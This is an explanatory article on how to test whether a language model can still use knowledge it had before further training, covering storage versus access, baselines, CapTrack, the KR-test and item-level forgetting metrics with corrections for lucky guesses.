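# Checking that a language model can still use what it knew before further training

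## What it means for a capability to remain accessible

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually keep training a model after it works, on medical questions, conversations or computer code, and afterwards it sometimes misses questions that it used to get right. The model may have lost the knowledge behind those answers, or it may still have that knowledge but no longer use it to answer. Researchers have several ways of trying to tell these cases apart, but none is generally accepted.

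What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A program called a tokenizer splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's layers turn these tokens into lists of numbers called hidden states, and the network uses the last of these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat the model as ending with these scores. A separate procedure converts the scores into probabilities and picks either the likeliest token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the network runs again. A small change inside the model may therefore move the right token from first place to second at the start of an answer, and the model may then write something entirely different.

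Further training means any later training that changes the model's weights. In continued pretraining, the model predicts more running text, often from a single field. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with the answers developers want, and preference training uses pairs of answers that people or another model have ranked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often run several of these in a row. In every case, "the old model" means the model before the further training, and "the new model" means the model after it.

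### Storage, access and expression

Suppose that before further training, a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra". Afterward, it may give the same answer, or it may write three sentences about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne that end with Canberra, which a grading program that accepts only the bare name would mark wrong. It may also answer "Sydney", yet fill in "Canberra" when it continues an encyclopedia paragraph about the Australian parliament. Or the weights may no longer connect Australia's capital to Canberra at all, in which case no prompt will produce the name except by luck.

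Storage means that the weights contain the information needed to answer. Access means that the model uses that information when someone asks in a stated way. The long-winded answer about Sydney and Melbourne is an expression failure, because its substance is right but its form, length or format is wrong. The model that writes "Sydney" but completes the encyclopedia paragraph correctly has lost access to the fact but still stores it. Only a model that has lost the link to Canberra altogether has forgotten in the everyday sense.

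Expression failures can have mundane causes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the first results for one model showed a loss after fine-tuning because a bug had put a stray marker in front of correct answers, and the automatic judge scored them as wrong. Fixing the bug turned the loss into a gain. In other cases the model's own output causes the failure. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, describe models that, after further training on code, may answer a question about a US president and then continue into program code. That code often contains answers too, which makes it hard for the grader to find the real one.

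Psychologists separated storage from access in human memory sixty years ago. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played lists of words to 929 high-school students around Toronto. The words were grouped by category, and each group came after its category name, so students heard "crimes" before "treason" and "theft". Half of the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines. The other half had the category names on their answer sheets and remembered more words, 126% more on the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Both halves had heard the same lists under the same conditions, so their memories must have held the same things when the test began. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, many of the words that students failed to recall without the category names were available but not accessible.

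They also considered whether students were guessing, since a student who reads "crimes" may guess "treason" without remembering it. They used word-association norms to estimate the effect of guessing on the list where the category names helped least, excluding one list where the difference was not significant. Guessing would supply an estimated 0.16 of a word, while the actual advantage was 1.7 words. Anyone who gives a language model a hint also has to rule out guessing. The experiment is easier to run on a model in one respect, because the tester can put both forms of the question to exactly the same weights and need not rely on two groups of students being alike.

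### Catastrophic and spurious forgetting

Computer scientists use the term catastrophic forgetting for the severe damage that training on new material can do to the knowledge and skills a network acquired earlier. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trace the idea to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Researchers have usually inferred the damage from a fall in the score, but a score can fall for other reasons. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, hypothesised that a model infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The score could then fall even though the model still has the knowledge.

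Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* for a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The speed of the losses made them suspicious. Safety training with over 100,000 examples seemed to vanish after fine-tuning on ten contrary ones, and ten more examples brought it back. They then studied this pattern under tighter control with invented biographies. They describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and task alignment, which is the model's ability to apply what it has stored to a particular kind of task. A product would be more accurate than a sum, because a model that has all of one and none of the other scores close to zero.

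A single training run can both hide and erase knowledge. Palit and colleagues find a shift common to all the old facts, which hides them but can reverse itself, and a slow erosion of individual facts, which lasts. They call only the erosion catastrophic. Storage is also a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no verdict on it depends on a cutoff. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines facts that a model could no longer answer questions about after twenty successive training updates, each adding a new fact. It finds that when a fact had been taught by repeating one statement, the statement kept a median 69% of the rise in log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gives the statement) that the original update produced.

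### Accessible under which conditions?

Harding and Sharadin compare the prompt and the procedure for picking tokens to the lighting in a room where an expert sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Bad light makes the expert perform worse without reducing the expert's skill. They think it is too generous, however, to say that a model has an ability whenever some conditions exist under which it reliably succeeds. For example, if a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model can give the right answer even if it can't add.

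How much the choice of conditions matters is plain from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who use two standards side by side. They collect eight responses to each question and let $g(q)$ be the share of correct answers among those that the grader can mark right or wrong. A model encodes a fact $f$ if

$$\exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\quad g(q) > 0.5,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ holds two tasks that put the fact back into its original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. A model knows the fact if

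$$\forall q \in Q_f,\quad g(q) > 0.5,$$

where $Q_f$ holds four questions without the passage: two that ask for the answer and two that run in the reverse direction, each pair in different wordings. One success is enough for encoding, while knowing takes success on all four. By these standards the strongest models they tested encoded 95 to 98% of the facts and still failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Given room to reason, models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly.

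A fact can be accessible to different degrees. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts facts into four grades, from "highly known" to "unknown", according to how consistently a model answers across several prompts with randomly chosen examples.

Whether a capability counts as accessible depends as much on the number of attempts allowed as on the wording of the prompt. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will produce it at least once in twenty independent attempts with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With enough attempts, even a machine that emits random tokens will eventually write "Canberra". Human recall also varies between attempts. Koriat (2000) cites an experiment in which participants tried to recall a list three times in a row, and only about half of the words were recalled all three times.

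People can sometimes recall a word (produce it without being given candidates) that they fail to recognize (choose from given candidates). In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they made no mistakes. They then failed to recognize about 10% of the words they had learned. The partner word had been a better cue than seeing the word itself. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a model's recognition as the upper limit on its recall.

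A claim that a capability is "still accessible" must therefore specify the prompt, the number of attempts, the share that must succeed, and the budget. The budget covers how much the model may write before answering and, if the test includes training, how many examples and steps it uses. For example, someone else can check the claim "Asked in one plain sentence, without reasoning, the new model writes 'Canberra' in at least five of eight attempts." The old model must be tested under the same conditions, because otherwise the comparison measures the difference in conditions.

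### Why no test settles the matter

A model's weights contain no entry for Canberra that researchers could look up. They can search hidden states for traces of the fact, but Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably such methods show that a model encodes a fact. Partly for that reason, they define encoding by behavior. That leaves elicitation, which means any procedure intended to bring out what a model can do, such as a different prompt, more attempts or brief training.

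Successfully eliciting an answer is stronger evidence than failing to elicit it. If a new prompt produces "Canberra", the model can reach the answer under that prompt, provided the test did not supply it. A hint can give the answer away, and brief training can teach it again. A model that reasons at length may also work the answer out from other facts, which is why Calderon and colleagues exclude reasoning from their test of encoding. If the new prompt produces "Sydney", another might still produce "Canberra". Proving that the answer was erased would require showing that every possible attempt fails, and nobody can try them all. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token as a lower bound on what it encodes.

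A failed test is still some evidence that a fact has been lost. Let $s$ be the probability that a test elicits a fact stored in the weights, and $f$ the probability that it yields the right answer when the fact is not stored. A success multiplies the odds of storage by $s/f$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. Suppose a prompt has $s = 0.3$ and $f = 0.01$. One success raises the odds thirtyfold, while one failure lowers them by less than a third. If $s$ were 0.95, a failure would be strong evidence of loss, cutting the odds to about a twentieth. A four-way multiple-choice question has an $f$ of about 0.25, so a right answer can at most quadruple the odds. Nobody knows $s$ for the facts in doubt, so testers have to estimate it on controls, where they already know whether the fact is stored, and hope that these resemble the other cases.

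An unchanged average score does not show that a model can still use everything it knew. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compares clinical models with the general models they came from on German-language benchmarks. In all eight combinations of model size and family, the version that the developers had trained further and then merged matched or exceeded the original's average, and the paper concludes that no catastrophic forgetting occurred. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) finds "no evidence of catastrophic forgetting" in a similar comparison for a medical consultation speech model, with minor declines on a few tests. Both may be right about the broad picture, but gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Harmon and colleagues object that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

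The question format can also hide a loss. After Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical exam questions in *Knowing but Not Saying*, its multiple-choice scores on general knowledge held steady, but its exact-match score on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%. Four of the five German benchmarks list possible answers, so their average would be less sensitive to this kind of loss.

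### Who needs to know, and what they would do

The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 shows how differently interested parties can judge a change in a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June versions and found considerable changes, some for the worse, including that the model followed simple formatting instructions less well. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that capability and behavior are different, and that a model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. The same article acknowledges that this distinction is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working, and even less to a company that has built a product on them. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* notes that such changes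 are also a problem for researchers who rely on the model.

Lost access is a real loss for such customers, who can usually do nothing about it except rewrite their prompts. A developer who holds the weights has more options, and the right one depends on the cause. An expression failure calls for a better grader, a request for short answers or an example of the wanted format. If the model has lost access, a different prompt or room to reason may be enough, and if not, a little more training can restore its use of the knowledge it still has. If the knowledge has been erased, the developer can train on the missing material again, go back to the old weights, or supply the facts in the prompt.

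If a team mistakes a formatting fault for erasure, it will pay for training the model does not need and risk new losses. If it instead mistakes erasure for lost access, it may fine-tune the model on facts the model no longer knows, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* finds that fine-tuning on unknown facts leads a model to forget facts it already had.

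## Choosing what to check and recording a baseline before training

A developer can tell that a model has lost something only by comparing it with its earlier version. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and measuring that change requires a record of the earlier outputs. Much of the work of checking for losses therefore comes before training starts.

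### What to fix in advance

The developer should keep a complete copy of the old model: its weights, its tokenizer, the template that wraps each question and the version of the software that runs the network. The developer should also save the test items, the exact prompts, the grader and the decoding settings with it. The main decoding setting is temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

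For models that reason before they answer, the amount of reasoning is a setting too. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys and its capability evaluations at the highest, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. A capability test repeated at the lowest setting might show a loss that training did not cause.

Saving the full text of every answer as well as the mark lets the team repair a faulty grader and grade both models again. If another language model does the grading, the team should record its version too. The team should also ask the old model every question twice. At temperatures above 0, some answers will go from right to wrong between the two runs, and the number that do shows how much apparent loss to expect without any training.

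The team then has to decide, before it sees any results, what loss would be unacceptable. A hospital may not care if its model forgets film trivia, but it may refuse to deploy a model that misses one in a hundred of the drug interactions it used to catch. It takes many hundreds of test items to detect a loss that small. The team also has to decide which direction of change counts as worse, since shorter answers might be a fault in a tutor but an improvement in a tool for paramedics.

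It also matters when a team runs the tests. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models that first learned sequences from an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences that avoided some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules when they generated text, but they could still interpret them in context and use them for prediction until much later in fine-tuning. A team should save copies of the model during training, because testing only at the end of a long run can't show whether a skill went out of use before it decayed.

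### If nobody kept the old model

If a team keeps only the old model's average score, it can tell whether the average has changed but little else. If it also saves the old model's answers, it can see which questions the new model no longer answers correctly, but only among the questions someone thought to ask. Suppose users complain that the new model can't convert recipes to metric units. If the baseline had no such question and the old weights are gone, the team can't find out whether the old model could do it.

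New prompts have the same problem. If a more helpful prompt raises the new model's score from 60% to 70%, the old model might have reached 85% with that prompt, or it might not have improved at all. Comparing the two models' hidden states or undoing part of the weight change requires the old weights.

Published scores are a poor substitute for recording a baseline. According to its changelog, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrected one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and changed the name of another benchmark from OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified throughout. The first error was trivial, but the second could have led someone to run the wrong test. Customers who can reach a model only over the internet can't save its weights, so they should save its answers, and token probabilities where the provider offers them, while the old version is still available.

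### Where the items come from

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually don't know what its training data contained, so the easiest option is to test it on broad public benchmarks, which cover many subjects and come with graders. But many of the questions may be useless for detecting forgetting, because the model couldn't answer them to begin with. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers of 800 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. The identifier for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. The model got 43 right, so the other 757 terms could be used to measure learning but not forgetting.

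Very easy benchmarks have the opposite problem. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that its recent models score almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, so the set no longer shows small changes. The probability a model gives to the right answer can fall a lot before it gets an easy question wrong, so it helps to record that probability as well as the score.

A better use of the questions is to ask the old model a large pool of them and keep those it answers reliably. The runs that select the items must be separate from the runs that form the baseline. An item that the old model gets right half of the time has an even chance of passing a one-attempt filter, and then an even chance of failing the next attempt, even without training. If the filtering attempt is also the baseline, many such items will seem to have been lost in training. Requiring seven right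 answers out of eight removes most of them, but it also removes facts that the old model knows weakly, which may be the ones most at risk. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi looked for weak knowledge by drawing 50 answers per term at temperature 1 and checking whether at least one was right.

When the old model's training data are public, the team can test on the data directly. For open models such as OLMo and Pythia, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, measured how much less predictable documents from the training corpora became to the model after fine-tuning. This method needs no questions or grader, but a document can become less predictable because fine-tuning has shifted the style of text the model predicts, even if the model has lost no facts. When the training data are secret, the nearest equivalent is a text the model very probably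 saw in training, such as an encyclopedia.

### Turning a text into items: the KR-test

*Beyond Perplexity* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents the Knowledge Retention test, or KR-test, which uses items generated automatically from a text. A strong language model, the "teacher", splits the text into passages that make sense on their own and writes several items for each. Every item has a short context, a true continuation that the passage supports, and a false continuation of similar length, syntax and style. In one item from Wikipedia, the context concerns the first report of the fungus *Geopyxis carbonaria* from Turkey. In the true continuation, its North American range extends north to Alaska, while in the false one it is limited to the southern United States.

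The model under test writes nothing. It assigns probabilities to the tokens of both continuations. A continuation $y$ that follows the context $c$ gets the score

$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $n$ is the length of the shorter continuation. The model passes the item if the true continuation has the higher score. Every extra token lowers the sum, so without the cut at $n$ the longer sentence would start at a disadvantage. But the cut can remove the very words that make a sentence false. Counted in words, the comparison for the fungus ends at "extends only to the", before the false sentence has named a place.

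To check the items, Zibakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the source passages and had it choose between the continuations. It chose correctly 99.56% of the time, so nearly all the items have a clear answer. Ordinary pretrained models, which weren't given the passages, scored close to chance, which Zibakhsh and colleagues take as a sign that surface cues don't give the answers away. Because the items came from Wikipedia articles, which are common in training data, the low scores also suggest that a model can see a text in training without learning its facts. A team recording a baseline therefore has to check which facts the old model knows, even when it saw the text, and allow for the model guessing right on about half of the items it doesn't know.

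The model doesn't write an answer in the KR-test, so a long-winded answer or a stray symbol can't cause a failure. If the new model still prefers the true sentence but writes something false when asked, some of the information is probably still there. But as Zibakhsh and colleagues point out, a preference for the right sentence doesn't guarantee that the model will state the fact in its own words. They built the test, and used it in their experiments, to measure how well a model learns the text it is being fine-tuned on. Anyone who uses it to look for losses in older knowledge would be extending it, and should record the difference between the two sums for each item, because a very small change can turn a bare pass into a fail.

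### CapTrack and losses outside the facts

A baseline that tests only facts would miss many of the changes that users notice. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 80B Next further on legal material. Its scores on two popular benchmarks barely changed, rising by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and by 0.7% on a test of following instructions. But its performance in languages other than English fell by 16.4%.

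CapTrack sorts what a model does into three groups and tests each with existing benchmarks, 28 in all. The suite has about 19,300 samples. (The itemised list adds up to 14,541, perhaps because it counts reworded and reformatted copies of the same questions once.)

| Group | What it covers | Largest average fall in a model family after supervised fine-tuning on legal data |
|---|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, robustness to rewording and to other languages | Other languages, −29.4% (Llama) |
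| WILL: what it does by default | Willingness to answer, completeness, length and style | Responding to prompts with the question missing, −54.9% (Gemma) |
| HOW: how it executes instructions | Following constraints and formats, using tools, keeping commitments over several turns, handling long texts, citing sources | Conversations of several turns, −16.6% (Llama) |

Thede and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on general material mixed with either legal or medical material, using supervised fine-tuning (60,000 examples), preference training (126,000 examples) or one after the other. They report every change relative to the old model's score, in five bands: none (a fall of less than 1%), minor (1 to 5%), moderate (5 to 10%), major (10 to 20%) and catastrophic (over 20%). "Catastrophic" describes only the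 size of the fall, so a model in that band may still have the knowledge.

The bands can serve as ready-made limits, but they use relative changes, which can mislead. A drop from 80 to 77 points counts as a minor loss (3.75%), while a drop from 20 to 17 counts as a major one (15%), even though both models lose the same number of right answers. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that using relative changes makes strong models look more stable than weak ones.

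Supervised fine-tuning caused an average loss of 12.66%, compared with 2.71% for preference training, when the researchers matched the amount and mix of data and the training settings. Preference training after fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. For example, it reduced Llama's drop in instruction-following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Larger models did not consistently lose less. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data did not consistently help either, so a team still needs the check even if its training material is broad.

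The largest fall in the table may not be a loss. For that test, Thede and colleagues took long prompts with a question at the end and deleted the last 100 tokens, including the question. They then counted how often the model tried to respond and how often it refused. Gemma refused far more often after fine-tuning, but that may be sensible when the prompt no longer contains a question. The researchers say such shifts can be good or bad depending on the use, so a team should decide in advance which direction of change counts as harm.

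### Is benchmark accuracy what a model can do "if prompted ideally"?

CapTrack's first group of tests doesn't measure what a model can do under ideal prompting, although the paper describes it that way. Thede and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0 with the same decoding settings, and they deliberately avoided tuning anything for a particular model or benchmark. This makes the comparison between the old and new models fair, but it doesn't find the best prompt for either. The group also includes a test of how much accuracy changes when someone rewords the question, and rewording would make no difference under ideal prompting.

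Changes in default habits can also lower accuracy scores. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama models wrote answers that were 35.8% shorter by CapTrack's measure of length and used 13.6% fewer reasoning steps on the reasoning benchmarks. Most of the decline in the knowledge category came from mathematics and code, where a model that writes out less of its working may well make more mistakes. If so, CapTrack counts a change in habit as a loss of competence. Mathematics scores partly recovered after preference training, which fits this explanation, but the preference data included reasoning and code, so the models may instead have relearned some of what they had lost.

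CapTrack keeps many expression failures from lowering its accuracy scores. When a multiple-choice answer doesn't have the expected form, a language model checks whether it means the same as the correct option. The scores still measure accuracy under one reasonable prompt, which is a lower limit on what the model can do under the best prompt. To get closer to the model's best performance, a team would have to give both models several prompts, including some with worked examples. A drop in the first group is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge or lost access to it.

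### Can anyone predict which items will be lost?

A team that knew which items were at risk of being forgotten could concentrate its baseline on them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned a model for 20 passes over the data and tracked the 43 gene identifiers it knew at the start. The data included 22 of these identifiers but not the other 21. The model got 24 wrong at least once, though it may have later answered some of them correctly again.

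Inclusion in the training data was the only significant predictor of whether an identifier stayed correct. The hazard ratio was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32), so at any stage, an identifier that was still correct had about a tenth of the risk of going wrong if it was in the training data. Baseline items that also occur in the new training data will therefore stay correct more often and make the model seem to have retained more than it has, so the team should remove them or count them separately.

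How well the model knew an identifier before further training, judged by 50 sampled answers, did not predict whether the model lost it. This is poor evidence that prior knowledge doesn't matter, because the analysis had only 24 losses for five predictors, and the interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.16 to 4.65. The 43 items also can't have differed much on this measure, since a model that gives an identifier as its most likely answer will nearly always produce it at least once in 50 attempts.

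Two years earlier, Jin and Ren had tried to predict losses from the pattern of earlier losses. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks, measured the damage to about 140,000 training documents each time, and put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. Three numbers per task and three per document were enough to approximate the table:

$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{3} \alpha_k^{(i)} \beta_k^{(j)},$$

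where $z_{ij}$ is the damage that task $i$ does to document $j$. The approximation explained about 70% of the variation. Even one number for each explained more than half, which means that to a large extent the same documents suffer whatever the task is. For a new task, Jin and Ren measured the damage to 30 documents and filled in the rest of the row, much as a film service guesses a customer's ratings from a few that it has.

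On an instruction-tuned OLMo model, the best method predicted which correct answers would become wrong with an F1 score of 58.16, against 6.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of losses that the method predicts with the share of its predicted losses that actually occur, and a perfect score is 100. On kinds of tasks new to the method, the scores were around 43 or 44. The 30 measurements require a model that has already had some of the new training, so the method can reduce testing but can't replace a baseline. It also needs the old training data, and the pattern was less simple in newer and more capable models.

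They found almost no correlation between the damage to a document and how similar its text was to the new task (−0.049 when similarity was measured by word overlap). A team that fine-tunes on contract law therefore shouldn't limit its baseline to law.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to forecast forgetting using only measurements made before the runs they wanted to predict. For each fact they recorded the margin, the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong answer among four candidates. The model gets the fact wrong once the margin falls below zero. By making small changes to the weights and repeating a reference run, they could predict how further small changes would affect the margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting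 failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the method.

They had more success with the modest goal of setting an upper limit on the probability that a given fact is forgotten. The limit applies only to facts whose response to nudges changes during the run by less than the distance between their margin and a boundary just above zero. For those facts, it held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. The runs were short, mostly 40 steps, and trained small add-on matrices with plain gradient descent. With Adam, the kind of optimiser that CapTrack and many developers use, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps. For now, a team can record each item's margin, which takes little compute, but it still has to test the new model.

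### What developers report about their own models

Outsiders rarely have the old weights of a commercial model, so they depend on system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. Some of the 2026 cards report regressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts on aims its developer doesn't want. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document, Opus 4.7 is worse than Opus 4.6 at finding several pieces of information scattered through a long text.

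In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi reads OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 as showing slightly weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 99.8% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 97.1%, but thezvi considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test.

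A reader may have to look for such results, because the introductions to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describe the gains over earlier models. The choice of predecessor also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

A successor may also be a newly trained network rather than the old one with more training, in which case a lower score isn't forgetting in the sense used here. The cards' percentages are averages, so they don't show exactly what share of attacks the old model resisted and the new one did not. For prompt injection, the range is narrow because GPT-5.4 Thinking had almost no room to improve. If both models faced the same attacks, the share that it resisted and GPT-5.5 did not is between 3.5% and 3.7%. If the old score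 had been 60% and the new one 56.5%, that share could have been anything from 3.5% to 43.5%.

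## Comparing the two models item by item

A team that has both models' answers to every question can count what the new model lost instead of working it out from two averages. Harmon and colleagues built their method on such a count and applied it to nearly 30 pairs of old and new models.

Take an invented case in which a team asks both models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The old model gets 800 right and the new model 700. Each question then has one of four outcomes:

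| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The 150 questions that only the old model answers correctly are lost items, and the 50 that only the new model answers correctly are gained items. Harmon and colleagues call the share of lost items forgetting ($F$) and the share of gained items backward transfer ($BT$):

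$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}} = 0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 0 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}} = 1\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ is 1 if the old model gets question $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and $a_i^{\text{post}}$ is the same for the new model. In the example, $F$ is 15% and $BT$ is 5%. $F - BT$ always equals the fall in the average, here 10 points, but the averages alone are consistent with anywhere from 100 to 300 lost items.

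### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of the 150 lost items may be questions that the old model never knew and happened to guess. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. With four options, a guessing model is wrong three times for every time it is right, so the share of lucky guesses is a third of the share of wrong answers. In general, for a model with accuracy $\bar{a}$,

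$$x = \frac{1-\bar{a}}{k-1}.$$

The old model got 200 questions wrong, so it probably guessed about 67 right and knew the other 733. The same arithmetic gives the new model 100 lucky guesses and 600 known answers.

An item can look lost by chance if the old model guessed it right and the new model gets it wrong. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two shares to get a chance baseline, and subtract it from $F$:

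$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}^{\text{post}}) = \frac{0.2}{3}\times 0.3 = 2\%, \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\,0) = 13\%.$$

The baseline for gained items is also 2%, which leaves an adjusted $BT$ of 3%. They report each figure next to a ceiling, because a model can't forget what it never knew. The ceiling on forgetting is the share of questions that the old model knew:

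$$F_{\text{max}} = \max\left(\frac{k\,\bar{a}^{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right) = 73.3\%.$$

So the new model has forgotten 13 of a possible 73 points, or a little under a fifth of what the old model knew.

The baseline rests on a weak assumption, that the new model misses the 67 questions the old model guessed correctly at its average rate for all questions, 30%, which makes 20 chance losses. If the further training didn't supply those answers, the new model would have to guess too, and it would be wrong about three times out of four. That would make 50 chance losses, raising the baseline to 5% and lowering the adjusted forgetting to 10%.

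The new model may also have learned nothing, since it would guess correctly on a quarter of the 200 items the old model got wrong, which is 50, exactly the number of gained items. The number of known answers would have fallen by 133, from 733 to 600, but only 100 of these would show up as lost items because the new model would guess the other 33 correctly.

Harmon and colleagues state that their baseline requires guesses before and after training to be independent. It also requires the new model to do as well on the guessed questions as on the rest. That holds when both models guess on every question, as in their example of two coin-flipping models with two options, where the formula correctly gives 25%. The more questions the models can answer without guessing, the further the formula falls below what fresh guessing would produce.

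However, a real model that doesn't know an answer may favour the same option every time, and further training may not change this tendency. Most lucky guesses then stay right, and the true baseline is close to zero.

The paper's illustration seems to contain an arithmetic slip. In the example, accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80% to 70%, raw forgetting is 10%, and the adjusted figure is "only about 6%", but the formula gives 8%. The 6% figure appears in both Harmon and colleagues' first version and the conference paper.

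### Answers that change without any training

If the team ran the old model twice before training, with different random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random choice of tokens), the two runs show how much its guesses vary. In the example, the old model doesn't know 267 answers. If it guesses afresh each time, a quarter of these will be right in the first run, and three quarters of those will be wrong in the second. About 50 items will therefore seem lost and another 50 gained without any further training. The published formula would subtract only 1.3% for this comparison and give 3.7% forgetting. If the two runs show ten lost items instead of 50, most of the guesses repeat and the smaller baseline is more accurate.

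Models' answers also vary on questions where they aren't simply guessing. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, repeated an evaluation of an unchanged Llama model with 8 billion parameters at temperature 0. Between runs, 1.3% of the items flipped between right and wrong, though in theory none should have. With different hardware or software settings, 2.4 to 2.8% flipped. These flips are caused by rounding. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different sum, which may be enough to change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. At temperature 0.3, about 20% of the items in MMLU-Pro flipped from one run to the next.

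Other kinds of task show similar instability. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests whether models can operate particle-physics software. In five runs, 49 of its 280 combinations of model and task passed sometimes and failed other times. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reports that when one model was asked 1,162 questions about cause and effect under three seeds, its answers to 111 of them changed.

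An average score hides most changes in individual answers, because answers that become wrong cancel out answers that become right. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports three runs of each benchmark, and almost 90% of the scores varied by less than a point. The standard deviation reached 4.2 points on the least stable benchmark, which had only 100 questions. Even where a score was steady, the individual answers may have changed between runs.

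Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, ran every dataset with at least three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation shows how much the forgetting figure varies between seeds, but it doesn't correct for chance flips. If chance alone accounts for about 50 lost items in every run, the mean will be about 50 items too high, however small the standard deviation is.

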